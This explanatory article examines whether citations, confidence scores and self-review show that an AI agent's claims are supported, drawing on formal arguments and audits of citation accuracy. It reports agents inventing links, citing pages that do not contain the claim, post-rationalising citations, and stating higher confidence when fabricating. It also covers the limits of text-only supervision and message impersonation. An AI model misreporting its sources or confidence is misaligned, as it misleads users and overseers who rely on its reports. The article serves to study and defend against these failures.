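# What source links, confidence scores and self-review can and cannot show about an AI agent's claims

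## What it means for an agent's claim to be supported

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), software that generates text piece by piece, to choose the steps of a task and carry them out through other software. People use agents to look up rules, compare treatments and write research reports. Agents write fluently, and their well-founded and baseless sentences look alike, so developers add features to help readers decide what to rely on. Three common features are web links attached to claims, reports of how confident the agent is, and self-review, in which the agent checks its draft before answering.

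He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, write that source URLs, confidence scores and self-reflection "do not jointly enforce" the conditions that a claim should meet before an agent asserts it. This single sentence in their introduction motivates their own proposal, a check outside the model that releases a claim only when every condition holds. On its own, it is an opinion that needs evidence. Their paper deals only with what an agent tells people about itself, its user and their relationships, but the point extends easily to an agent that reports a tax threshold or a drug dose. Whether it is correct depends on what the conditions are and what each safeguard can do to enforce them.

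### Where an agent's claims come from

A language model on its own answers from patterns it learned in training. An agent adds tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a database. The model writes a request, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the output to the text the model processes before continuing. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a paper on limiting what document-reading agents disclose, describes this as a loop in which the model decides when it needs a search, writes the query and chooses its next step based on the results. Because each step depends on earlier results, nobody knows in advance which documents the agent will access.

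Much of what comes back is passages retrieved from web pages or a private document store. Answering from such passages is called retrieval-augmented generation. Many agents also have a memory that keeps material between sessions. It may hold whole conversations, but often a model rewrites them into short facts, a step known as memory consolidation. The agent may later work from a line such as "user prefers short answers" without the conversation it came from.

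A sentence in the final answer can come from any of these, or from nothing but the model's training. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, points out that even a correct answer does not show which evidence supported its claims or how memory shaped the agent's decisions. This is laborious to work out for deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main work for a careful reader of such a report is tracing which passage supports which sentence.

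Tracing has to start from single claims that a reader can check one at a time, and isolating them takes some care. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, use the musician George Harrison as their example. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is. Adding Harrison's name does not help much, because he was 25 for only one year and the sentence does not say when. A reader can check that Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Some claims also need a date to have a definite meaning. Harrison died in November 2001, so the sentence "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now.

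Evidence supports a claim when it gives good reason to assert the claim. Support is weaker than proof, so a supported claim can still be false.

### Seven questions about a claim

"Is this supported?" runs together several questions that need different checks. A reader may want to know:

- Does the cited source exist?
- Does it contain the claim?
- Did the model rely on it?
- Is the claim true?
- Is it current?
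- Is the source independent of the other sources?
- May the agent tell this to this person?

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest question to settle. Language models sometimes cite documents that nobody ever wrote, but Wallat, Heuss and colleagues regard these references as relatively easy to spot (*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, 2024). In an audit of deep research agents, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues test for existence by fetching each link, which fails if it returns an error, times out or blocks access (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026). Some failed links will lead to real pages behind a paywall, or to pages that the owner took down after the agent cited them.

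It takes more judgement to decide whether the source contains the claim. Rashkin and colleagues count a claim s as attributable to a cited passage P if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", with s understood as of a particular time. The passage need not contain the claim word for word. Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date are enough to establish an age of 25. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films establish a total of 558 for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, provided the reader knows that these are the three films and that all the figures refer to the theatrical editions. Onweller and colleagues point out that a source can be relevant to a claim and still lack the specific facts, numbers or dates in it. For example, a page on how to apply for a benefit is relevant to a claim about its income limit but may not mention the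 limit, which is easy to miss when skimming.

A cited passage can contain a claim without having influenced the agent's answer. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model asked to name the capital of Germany and given two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model could produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite the first document because it agrees, which they call post-rationalisation. They consider a citation faithful only if the agent retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. Inspecting the citation cannot show whether the document had that effect, because the output looks the same either way. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing evidence in generated answers, tests this more directly by removing the document and checking whether the answer or its citations change.

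If the cited document supports the answer "Berlin", how the model arrived at that one answer hardly matters. It matters more when a reader concludes from several accurate citations that the agent works from its sources, and then relies on it for a question where the training data were wrong. Information can also influence an agent without supporting anything. Wang and colleagues note that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action in this way.

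None of this shows whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their test, which takes the source as given, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate measure. If a source contains false information, an answer can be wrong even though its citation is correct. The same separation appears in database design. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) notes that attaching provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way, is not supposed to affect the conditions under which a statement is true. Wikidata, a public database of facts, stores claims with their provenance and a rank, which can be "deprecated".

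A claim can be wrong because it is out of date even when its source is reliable, so whether it is current is a separate question. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives examples from medicine and law. Doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped well, but official guidance has since withdrawn or narrowed such recommendations. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, which had required judges to defer to federal agencies for four decades. A legal guide from 2020 that relies on *Chevron* is genuine and was accurate when written. Its age alone does not make it wrong, since plenty of older law still applies. According to Ahmed and colleagues, what matters is whether the date of the question falls within the period when the document's content applies.

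When an agent offers several sources for one claim, the reader needs to know whether they are independent. Three news sites that rewrite the same press release share a single source root, the original from which the copies derive. If the release is wrong, so are all three. He and Yu count two items as independent only if each goes back to at least one recognised root and they have no root in common. By that standard, a reader cannot establish independence by counting links or noticing that the wording differs.

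Whether an agent may disclose a fact is separate from whether the fact is supported, but an agent that acts for people has to get both right. *Privacy Conductor* uses a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, under which five things must fit the norms of the situation: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and under what conditions it passes. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on what agents pass to outside services, gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate when an agent arranges a delivery but not in a request for product support. A fact can therefore be true, current and well supported, and still be inappropriate for an agent to repeat. Even a refusal can disclose information, since, as He and Yu point out, denying someone access to medical records confirms that the records exist.

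### The three safeguards

The source URL appears to show whether the source exists and whether it contains the claim. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page for the company's research agent, promises citations or source links "so you can verify the information". That is a fair description, because the link lets readers check the claim but leaves the checking to them. Many readers will also take a link as a sign that the model worked from the page, but how far this is justified depends on how the system produces its citations. Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards, so the link cannot show what the answer came from. Others generate the citation together with the text, and such a citation may reflect use of the source but does not guarantee it. Wang and colleagues therefore class a generated citation as the agent's own declaration, unlike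 events that the surrounding software logs.

A publisher can strengthen the link with a digital signature, a code that lets anyone confirm that the holder of a particular cryptographic key signed exactly this content. An authenticated source is one whose identity and unaltered content someone has verified in this way. Authentication rules out forgery and tampering, but not factual errors by the publisher.

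The confidence score appears to answer whether the claim is true. There are two main ways to get one. For verbalised confidence, the developer simply asks. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), the model first answers a question and then receives a follow-up message requesting the probability that its guess is correct, as a number between 0 and 1 with no explanation. Logit-based confidence skips the self-report and uses the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, the words or parts of words that it generates. In the version that the same paper describes, the developer gives the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and computes

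confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

from the probabilities of those two words at the first position of the reply. If "True" has a probability of 0.76 and "False" 0.04, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.76 / 0.80, or 95%. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a different logit-based score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets the square root of 0.36, which is 0.6. Taking the mean keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.

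Confidence scores are supposed to express how likely an answer is to be correct. The model produces them from the text in its context, without checking the outside world. Good scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match the share of answers that turn out to be right. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Of a hundred answers scored at 95%, about five should be wrong, but the scores don't identify which five.

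Self-critique appears to check whether an agent's claims follow from its sources and whether it has made a mistake. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives the basic sequence as generate, critique, revise. The model writes a draft, is prompted to find faults in it, and then rewrites it. Developers also use variants in which a different model acts as critic, or a tool such as a calculator or test suite supplies the feedback. A tool can provide information the model lacked, which the model can't get by rereading its own work. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, names circularity as the primary challenge for self-critique. Companies' descriptions of the feature can be more modest than readers might assume. Google's *Deep Research* page describes "multiple passes of self-critique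 to enhance clarity and detail", but a clear and detailed claim can still be false.

### A constructed example: the benefits limit

Suppose a benefits agency's website has a page with a valid digital signature that lists an income limit of $2,000. Last month the agency raised the limit to $2,400, but it announced the change in a separate notice and left the old page online. A person with an income of $2,200 asks an agent what the limit is. The agent finds the old page, reports $2,000, links the page, states 95% confidence and passes its own review. The person does not apply for a benefit that the agency would have granted.

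Every safeguard worked as intended. The link opens the agency's own site, and the signature confirms that nobody has altered the page. The page gives the figure of $2,000, so the answer also passes the "According to P, s" test. The 95% may be well calibrated, because official pages are usually right about official limits and this answer can be one of the five in a hundred that are wrong. The review found that the draft agrees with the page. Rasheed and colleagues describe the same weakness in research systems with a separate reviewer agent, which often shares the writer's evidence and so confirms that the report is consistent but misses errors made earlier in the process. Here the error is that the agent never retrieved a notice, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that internal feedback cannot identify information the model is missing.

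Two more sources would not necessarily have helped. If the agent had also found two advice websites that copied the limit from the agency's page, the reader would have seen three links that agreed, but all three would have depended on that page.

If the same exchange had taken place two months earlier, $2,000 would have been correct. The page, the signature, the link, the answer and the material available to the review would all have been the same, so apart from the date, the safeguards would have had nothing to distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. To tell them apart, the agent has to find the later notice, or the page has to give an expiry date for its figure.

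The superseded page is good evidence for the limit at the time it was published, and an agent that gave the $2,000 figure with that date would have been right. The page is poor evidence for today's limit, so the claim was arguably never supported, but none of the safeguards flagged the gap between the old limit and the current one. Checking that a source is up to date would not catch every error of this sort either. If a clerk at the agency had typed $2,040 in the new notice by mistake, the notice would be genuine, signed and up to date, and an agent would have good reason to repeat the figure. The claim would be supported but false, and catching the error would take a source that does not derive from the notice, such as the text of the regulation.

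## What formal arguments show about source labels, signatures and self-reports

The benefits limit example is a single constructed case, and a developer could reply that a better signature scheme or a more careful model would have caught the error. Several papers from 2026 prove which errors no such improvement can catch. Most of the proofs generalise a comparison from the example, where the safeguards received the same input before and after the limit changed and so could not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

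### Four inferences that fail

He and Yu model an agent's memory as a store of claims, each linked to what it derives from. A claim is *admitted* if it is in the version of the store that the agent treats as authoritative. It is *authenticated* if cryptography confirms where the record came from. It is *supported* if its evidence, and the steps from that evidence to the claim, satisfy a written policy. Whether the claim is true depends on the outside world, and their system does not try to decide it. They list four inferences that the system must not make, where ⇏ means "does not imply":

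- admitted ⇏ true
- authenticated ⇏ true
- supported ⇏ true
- not supported ⇏ not true

One counterexample is enough to refute each inference, and a single claim can provide counterexamples to all four. Suppose an AI agent that books flights must handle the claim that its user's passport expires in March 2029.

In the first case, the user typed the date from memory and got the year wrong. The agent stored it, so the claim is admitted and false. In the second, the passport office sends a record with a valid signature, but a clerk entered the wrong year, so the claim is authenticated and false. In the third, the policy requires two records with no shared root. The user's recollection and the clerk's entry both give 2029, but the passport gives 2028. Two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, but if they do, the claim meets the policy and is still false. In the last, the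 agent has no record of the passport, which does expire in March 2029, so the claim is unsupported and true. The agent should tell the user that it has no record, but He and Yu's rules forbid it to deny the claim.

Whether a claim counts as "supported" here depends on the policy, and a developer can write a lax one. If the policy accepts any web page as evidence, every claim the agent copies from the web is supported. A stricter policy makes the third case rarer but cannot rule it out as long as sources contain errors.

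These statements are weak and only rule out treating a passed check as proof. A signed record from an office that is right 99 times in 100 is still good evidence for a date. He and Yu extend the point to two other things that people may mistake for evidence. How often a search returns a record reflects how someone built the index, and does not show that anyone has confirmed the record. And a statement does not become one of the agent's recorded claims just because a model can produce it.

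### Why text cannot establish its own origin

Authentication at least establishes where a record came from. Agents often do without it and give the model one long transcript of user messages, search results and tool outputs. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of provenance for a message in such a transcript. *Claimed* provenance is the origin given in the text itself, as in "my calculator showed 137". *Role-based* provenance is the message's position in the conversation format, such as the slot for tool results. *Authenticated* provenance is an origin established outside the text.

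Suppose a message giving the answer 137 is equally likely to come from a calculator or a person. The calculator always sends "Calculator result: 137". Most people write "I think it's 137", but 30% type the calculator's sentence word for word. A model that has to identify the source from the text alone can always attribute "I think it's 137" correctly to a person. Its best guess for the calculator's sentence is the calculator, which is wrong whenever a person typed it. That happens in 30% of half the messages, or 15% of all messages.

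Kawada and Kellis give the general formula. With equally likely origins, the lowest error rate that any rule can reach is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two origins give to the same set of transcripts. In the example, the calculator's sentence has a probability of 100% from one origin and 30% from the other. TV is therefore 0.7 and the error is 0.15, as before.

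The model does this well only because most people are not trying to deceive it. Someone who wants to pass for the calculator will send the calculator's sentence every time. TV then falls to 0 and the error rises to one half, the same as guessing at random. A larger model or better training cannot reduce this error, because the formula applies to every rule that uses only the transcript.

This also means that if a model trusts tools more because of how their messages read, anyone who can write such a message gets the same extra trust. The worry is realistic, since all nine models in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests adopted wrong answers more readily when the user attributed them to a calculator. Role-based provenance is harder to fake, because the chat software sets which slot a message goes into. But the slot only shows which channel delivered the text. For example, when a search tool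 fetches a web page, whatever the page's author wrote goes into the tool slot.

A tag can establish a message's origin if the agent's software checks it outside the transcript. Kawada and Kellis suggest a message authentication code, a short string that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The calculator and the agent's software share the key. The calculator sends the tag with its result, and the software accepts the message only if it computes the same tag from what it received. Someone without the key can copy the calculator's sentence but has a negligible chance of producing the right tag for a new message. A valid tag is therefore nearly certain if the message came from the calculator and nearly impossible if it came from an outsider, which brings TV close to 1 and the error close to 0.

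The tag check has to happen outside any text that an outsider can write, because an outsider could write "tag verified" there too. The key must stay secret. The tag should also cover a date or serial number, because anyone can resend an old message with its old tag. For published pages, a digital signature serves the same purpose without a shared secret.

### Why a verified origin leaves accuracy open

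Alpay and Alpay (2026) prove in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* that a signature cannot settle whether a statement is true. Their short proof compares two possible worlds with the same keys, signed statement and verifier input. The statement is true in one world and false in the other, which is possible if the signer can be mistaken. The verifier behaves the same way in both worlds, so it cannot be guaranteed to be right in both. For example, it would treat the benefits agency's signed notice the same way whether or not a clerk had mistyped the limit.

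The proof applies only to a verifier that has no information beyond the signed statement. A verifier that also knows how often the signer is wrong can reasonably estimate how likely the statement is to be true. This is a good reason to establish a statement's origin, since a verifier can't use a signer's track record without knowing who the signer is.

A signature shows who vouched for a record, but it doesn't show that the record is accurate. Alpay and Alpay consider a personal archive that contains diary entries, quoted messages and text from an AI assistant. The compiler signs every record, including the quotations, but the signature on a quotation doesn't show that the quoted person ever said those words. Similarly, if a news site signs an article about a minister's speech, the signature authenticates the article as the site's account. It doesn't show whether the account is accurate or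 whether what the minister said was true.

### Semantic laundering

A statement can also gain standing it has not earned without anyone forging anything. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe how this happens inside an agent. Their definition has four parts:

1. A statement starts out with weak grounds.
2. It passes through a boundary, such as a tool call.
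3. It comes out with strong standing in the system.
4. Nothing along the way has improved its grounds, which would take a new observation or a new rule of inference that someone has validated independently.

In one example, an agent calls a tool with the request "Diagnose patient symptoms". The tool is a wrapper around another language model, which returns a diagnosis of pneumonia and a recommendation of amoxicillin. This is a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.65, but the agent's software files it under observations, as it does everything a tool returns. The agent may then state the diagnosis as a fact, although nobody has taken an X-ray or run a blood test. Authentication would not help, because a tag would correctly confirm that the diagnosis tool had sent the message.

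As a remedy, Romanchuk and Bondar propose that the software record what kind of tool produced each result. *Observers*, such as sensors and database queries, report on the outside world. *Computations*, such as sorting and filtering, transform earlier observations by fixed rules. *Generators*, such as language models, produce new statements, which the software should never file as observations. In practice, the line between observers and generators is less clear. A database query reliably shows what the database contains, but a language model may have written the entry. A web search returns real pages, and some of them contain guesses. If the software classed the search tool as an observer and checked nothing further, those guesses would gain standing in the same way.

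They also state a theorem of "inevitable self-licensing", which has three assumptions:

- The software treats the agent's own statements and the results of tools as the same type of thing.
- It accepts tool results as observations, whatever the tool.
- Statements from language models can influence whether the agent asserts a claim, hedges it or declines to answer.

Under these assumptions, one language model's output can be grounds for another's, and using a better second model does not remove the circularity. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the theorem is perhaps most useful as a checklist for designers. The theorem no longer applies without the second assumption.

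Romanchuk and Bondar also hold that better reasoning adds nothing to the grounds for a statement unless it brings in new observations or validated rules, which seems too strong. If the second model is right more often than the first when both read the same patient notes, its agreement is some reason to believe the diagnosis, much as a specialist's opinion on an existing X-ray would be. The software is still wrong if it records that agreement as a new observation of the patient.

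### What a supervisor can learn from a model's reports about itself

When a model states its confidence or reviews its own draft, it produces more text. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) ask what a supervisor, which may be a person, a program or another model, can conclude from such text. They call a system *text-only* if the supervisor receives only the finished response, without token probabilities or a record of searches. A system that writes "I am 95% sure" can still be text-only, because that phrase is part of the response.

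Their two theorems concern a property they call epistemic honesty. A model has this property if, for some ε below one half, it answers correctly with probability at least 1 − ε when a question has an answer, and declines with probability at least 1 − ε when the question has none.

The first theorem is about a model whose only input is the question. Mason and Anand's example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one world the study exists, and in another there is no such researcher. Since the model receives the same question in both worlds, it gives each possible response with the same probability in both. If ε is 0.1, an honest model must give the correct answer at least 90% of the time in the first world and decline at least 90% of the time in the second. No such model can be honest in both worlds, because the probabilities of these two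 responses would add up to at least 180%.

An agent with a search tool can avoid this, because the search may find the study in one world and nothing in the other. The second theorem therefore concerns a supervisor with limited resources for checking answers. If an invented answer sounds plausible and checking it would take more resources than the supervisor has, the supervisor sees the same question, the same answer and no verdict in both worlds, and so gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no method of learning from these rewards can teach the agent to give the answer in one world and decline in the other. Adding more judges does not help if each one sees only what the previous one passed on.

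Mason and Anand checked the formal results by computer, so the remaining doubts are about how well the definitions fit real agents. The first theorem fits a chatbot without tools but not most agents. Its proof requires the model to have the same response probabilities in both worlds, but their definition of a system with retrieval allows those probabilities to differ. The proof therefore doesn't support their remark that the theorem still holds for a system that retrieves documents, as long as it outputs only text.

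The second theorem applies only to claims that take too much work to check. That is realistic for a citation to an obscure paper, but less so for a sum or a link that anyone can open. The theorem also assumes that each change to the model during training depends only on what the supervisor saw. In ordinary training, the change also depends on the model's input, including its search results. Suppose a supervisor rewards an agent for declining to answer after failed searches, on questions the supervisor can check. The agent may then do the same on questions the supervisor cannot check. This is not guaranteed, but the theorem does not rule it out. Mason and Anand also limit the result to supervision of systems already in use and exclude training on data that people had time to verify, which is a large exception for a theorem about learning.

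The text-only condition holds for many people who use a commercial model. According to Mason and Anand, early services exposed token probabilities, while current leading models typically export only text. The condition does not hold for a company that runs its own agent and logs every search and tool call. Mason and Anand say their result does not cover retrieval traces, cryptographically bound provenance, or designs in which a second judge consults the original material. The surrounding software has to produce the log, because if the model writes "I searched three databases" in its answer, the supervisor still has only text to check.

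Even a supervisor who sees only text may find useful signals in it, as Mason and Anand's data show. They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and the models stated higher confidence when they were making things up. Such scores are commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so a supervisor who reversed their confidence scores would get between 0.64 and 0.72. These models are small by the standards of 2026, so the reversal can't be expected to work on others. Still, the result shows that the theorems rule out a guarantee but leave open how much a supervisor can learn on average.

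Signals from inside the model don't guarantee accuracy either. Mason and Anand recommend entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On most of their questions, high entropy was a sign that the answer might be wrong. On citations the pattern reversed, with lower entropy for invented references than for real ones.

### Counting sources

People who cannot verify a report often look for a second one, which helps only if it is not a copy of the first. Alpay and Alpay trace each record to its source roots. A record that derives from nothing else is its own root, and any other record has all the roots of the records it derives from. Five summaries of one press release therefore share a single root and fail He and Yu's test of independence.

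Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. A source will confirm the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, one confirmation should therefore multiply a reader's odds that the claim is true by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, from 1:1 to 4:1.

| Evidence | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
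|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Two independent reports | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Two copies of one report | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

The copy repeats the first report whether the claim is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and adds no evidence. A reader who mistakes ten copies for ten independent reports will put the odds at about a million to one in favor of the claim, when there is still a one-in-five chance that it is false.

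The multiplication is valid only if the sources' errors are unrelated, and separate roots do not ensure that. Two laboratories may take their own measurements with the same faulty type of instrument. Alpay and Alpay warn that distinct roots can be correlated, and that a missing link in the records can hide a dependence. Relying on roots can also make a reader too cautious. If two reporters start from one press release and one of them also phones the factory, their articles share a root, but the phone call is new evidence.

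Many real cases lie between copying and independence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models a source that sends three reports, each right 65% of the time, and varies the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another is. The table gives the paper's figures for how many independent reports three agreeing ones are worth, and the resulting probability that a claim is true if it starts at even odds.

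| Correlation | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.65 |

A correlation of only 0.3 removes about two thirds of what the second and third reports could have added. For measurements with normally distributed errors of equal size, Shao and colleagues cite a formula under which k reports with correlation ρ are equivalent to k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, a hundred reports are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones.

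Some developers tell a model to count each source once. This is correct when the reports are copies, but it discards evidence when reports from one source are partly independent. Shao and colleagues tested the instruction on reports that shared a source label but had independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their probabilities were further from the correct ones than without it.

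The same caution applies to agents that confirm each other's conclusions. Kawada and Kellis point out that three agents with the same model, document collection or tool may provide much less evidence than their three separate messages appear to. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed, and acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% even when the agents decided by majority vote.

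### How often the failures occur

A proof that a check can fail does not show how often it fails. "Authenticated ⇏ true" holds whether the passport office gets one record in ten wrong or one in a million. Romanchuk and Bondar call their result architectural rather than empirical and give no failure rates. Kawada and Kellis write that how common such failures are in deployed scientific systems has yet to be measured.

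How strongly a reader should believe a claim depends on how often reports are copies. In the earlier example, where sources are right 80% of the time, a reader might see two reports that agree without knowing whether the second is a copy. The claim then has a probability of 0.86 if half of all second reports are copies, and 0.90 if a fifth are.

That share can only be estimated from data, and some data exist for news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Of the 150 matching pairs they labelled, 52 were the same news agency story carried by both outlets, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages. Removing the boilerplate, however, did not change the overall figure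 of 18.9%.

Metales and colleagues treat this as a lower bound. Their sample held about 28% of the full collection, so many articles' partners were missing from it. Their method also detected none of 200 articles that they had a language model reword as a test. The calculation requires a slightly different figure, the chance that two articles making the same claim share a root. That chance may well be higher, since a story that appears at many outlets is often one that an agency distributed. Counting copies also does not measure how often the original story was wrong.

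## Audits of the links in AI-written research reports

Researchers have directly measured how often source links fail. Several groups took reports from working agents, opened the links and compared each page with the claim beside it. Others ran experiments to test whether the model had relied on the page.

### Links that do not open

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web links in answers that ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had given to the same 100 research questions. They used a program to request every address. Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead, depending on the system, meaning that the server returned an error or never replied.

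A link may be dead because the page has gone offline or because the model made up the address. To tell these apart, Rao and colleagues looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. They counted an address as invented if the archive held no copy from any date. By this count, 3% to 13% of all links were invented. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved would count as invented. This particular error raises the rates, although Rao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds.

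Whether a dead link ever worked can indicate how the system produced it. OpenAI's deep research agent had 10.1% dead links but only 3.5% invented ones, so about two thirds of its dead links had once led to a page. This is consistent with an agent that really searches, since search indexes list some pages that no longer exist. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, the archive had no record of any dead link, which suggests that the models composed those addresses themselves, though each model's sample had only 300 to 400 links. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent gave the most links, 113 per question, and had the highest rates of dead links (18.5%) and invented links (13.3%).

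The share of dead links also varied with the subject of the question. In a second test, which covered 168,021 links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4% of Claude's links were dead for questions about mathematics and 17% for questions about medicine.

Dead links are the easiest fault in this section to fix, because a program can detect them without understanding the text. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests an address and checks the archive, and let them correct their own citations. Dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A separate breakdown in the same paper still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, and the tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. The model also has to act on the tool's warnings, and GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses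 that the tool had already flagged.

### Links that open but do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues, who tested whether links worked, also checked the content of the linked pages. They gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions, and told them to write reports with a link beside each claim. Software then extracted every sentence with its link and fetched the page. A language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates.

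The table shows Onweller and colleagues' results for eight of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
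| OSS-120B (open model) | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For the eleven leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the judge found support for only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks a few of GPT-5.4's links will nearly always land on relevant pages and may then stop checking, although about half of the pages don't contain the claim they are cited for. The three open models produced a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

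The judge gave a claim 1 if the page supported it and 0 if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain. A true claim therefore scored 0 if its link went to the wrong page. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether the link lets a reader verify the claim, but it does not show how many of the 52% of GPT-5.4's claims that failed were false and how many were true but poorly sourced.

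The way the software matched links to sentences probably lowers the scores as well. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every preceding sentence without its own link. For example, a report might say that a tram line opened in 2019, that it carries 40,000 people a day and that fares rose in March, with one link after the third sentence. If the linked page is a news story that covers only the fare rise, the software records one success and two failures, though many readers would take the link to support only the sentence about fares. A model that links every sentence would score higher under this rule than one that links once per paragraph, even if both used the same pages equally accurately.

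For the relevance check, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. If the support check used the same cutoff, the judge would have counted any figure further down a long page as missing. Onweller and colleagues tuned the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often its decisions matched people's. The gap between relevance and support, which appears for every model, is therefore safer to rely on than any single percentage.

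Other audits with different methods also find cited statements that their sources don't support. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) asked agents to survey academic topics. Its checker found the passage on the cited page that best matched each statement, then compared the two, which should miss fewer facts on long pages. The sources supported 79% of the cited statements from OpenAI's deep research agent and 73% of those from Google's. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou et al., 2025) audited public answer engines and research agents, including Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%.

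Li and colleagues also had two Gemini models with web access vote on whether the statements without citations were true. For OpenAI's agent, 96% passed. The two percentages measure different things, and uncited statements may well be easier, but the comparison is consistent with many unsupported claims being true but having the wrong link.

These audits all used a language model as judge. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published an audit with human judges. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists rated more than 3,000 answers to news questions. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the questions were in 14 languages and the assistants were the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC report that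 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common cause, affecting 31% of answers, ahead of factual accuracy at about a fifth. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other three assistants.

These figures count answers rather than links, and one answer can contain many links, so they aren't directly comparable with the other audits. "Sourcing" is also a broad category. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists invented links, sources that are hard for readers to access, and syndicated stories credited to the wrong outlet.

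In a later test, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, according to the Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* from TRT Haber, but Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said they were often incomplete or weakly sourced. In some cases the chatbots calculated a wrong figure instead of citing the official statistic.

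### What happens when the agent searches more

Onweller and colleagues tested whether an agent supports its claims better when it looks at more pages. They varied the maximum number of tool calls that two models could make before writing. The table shows the share of claims that the linked page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
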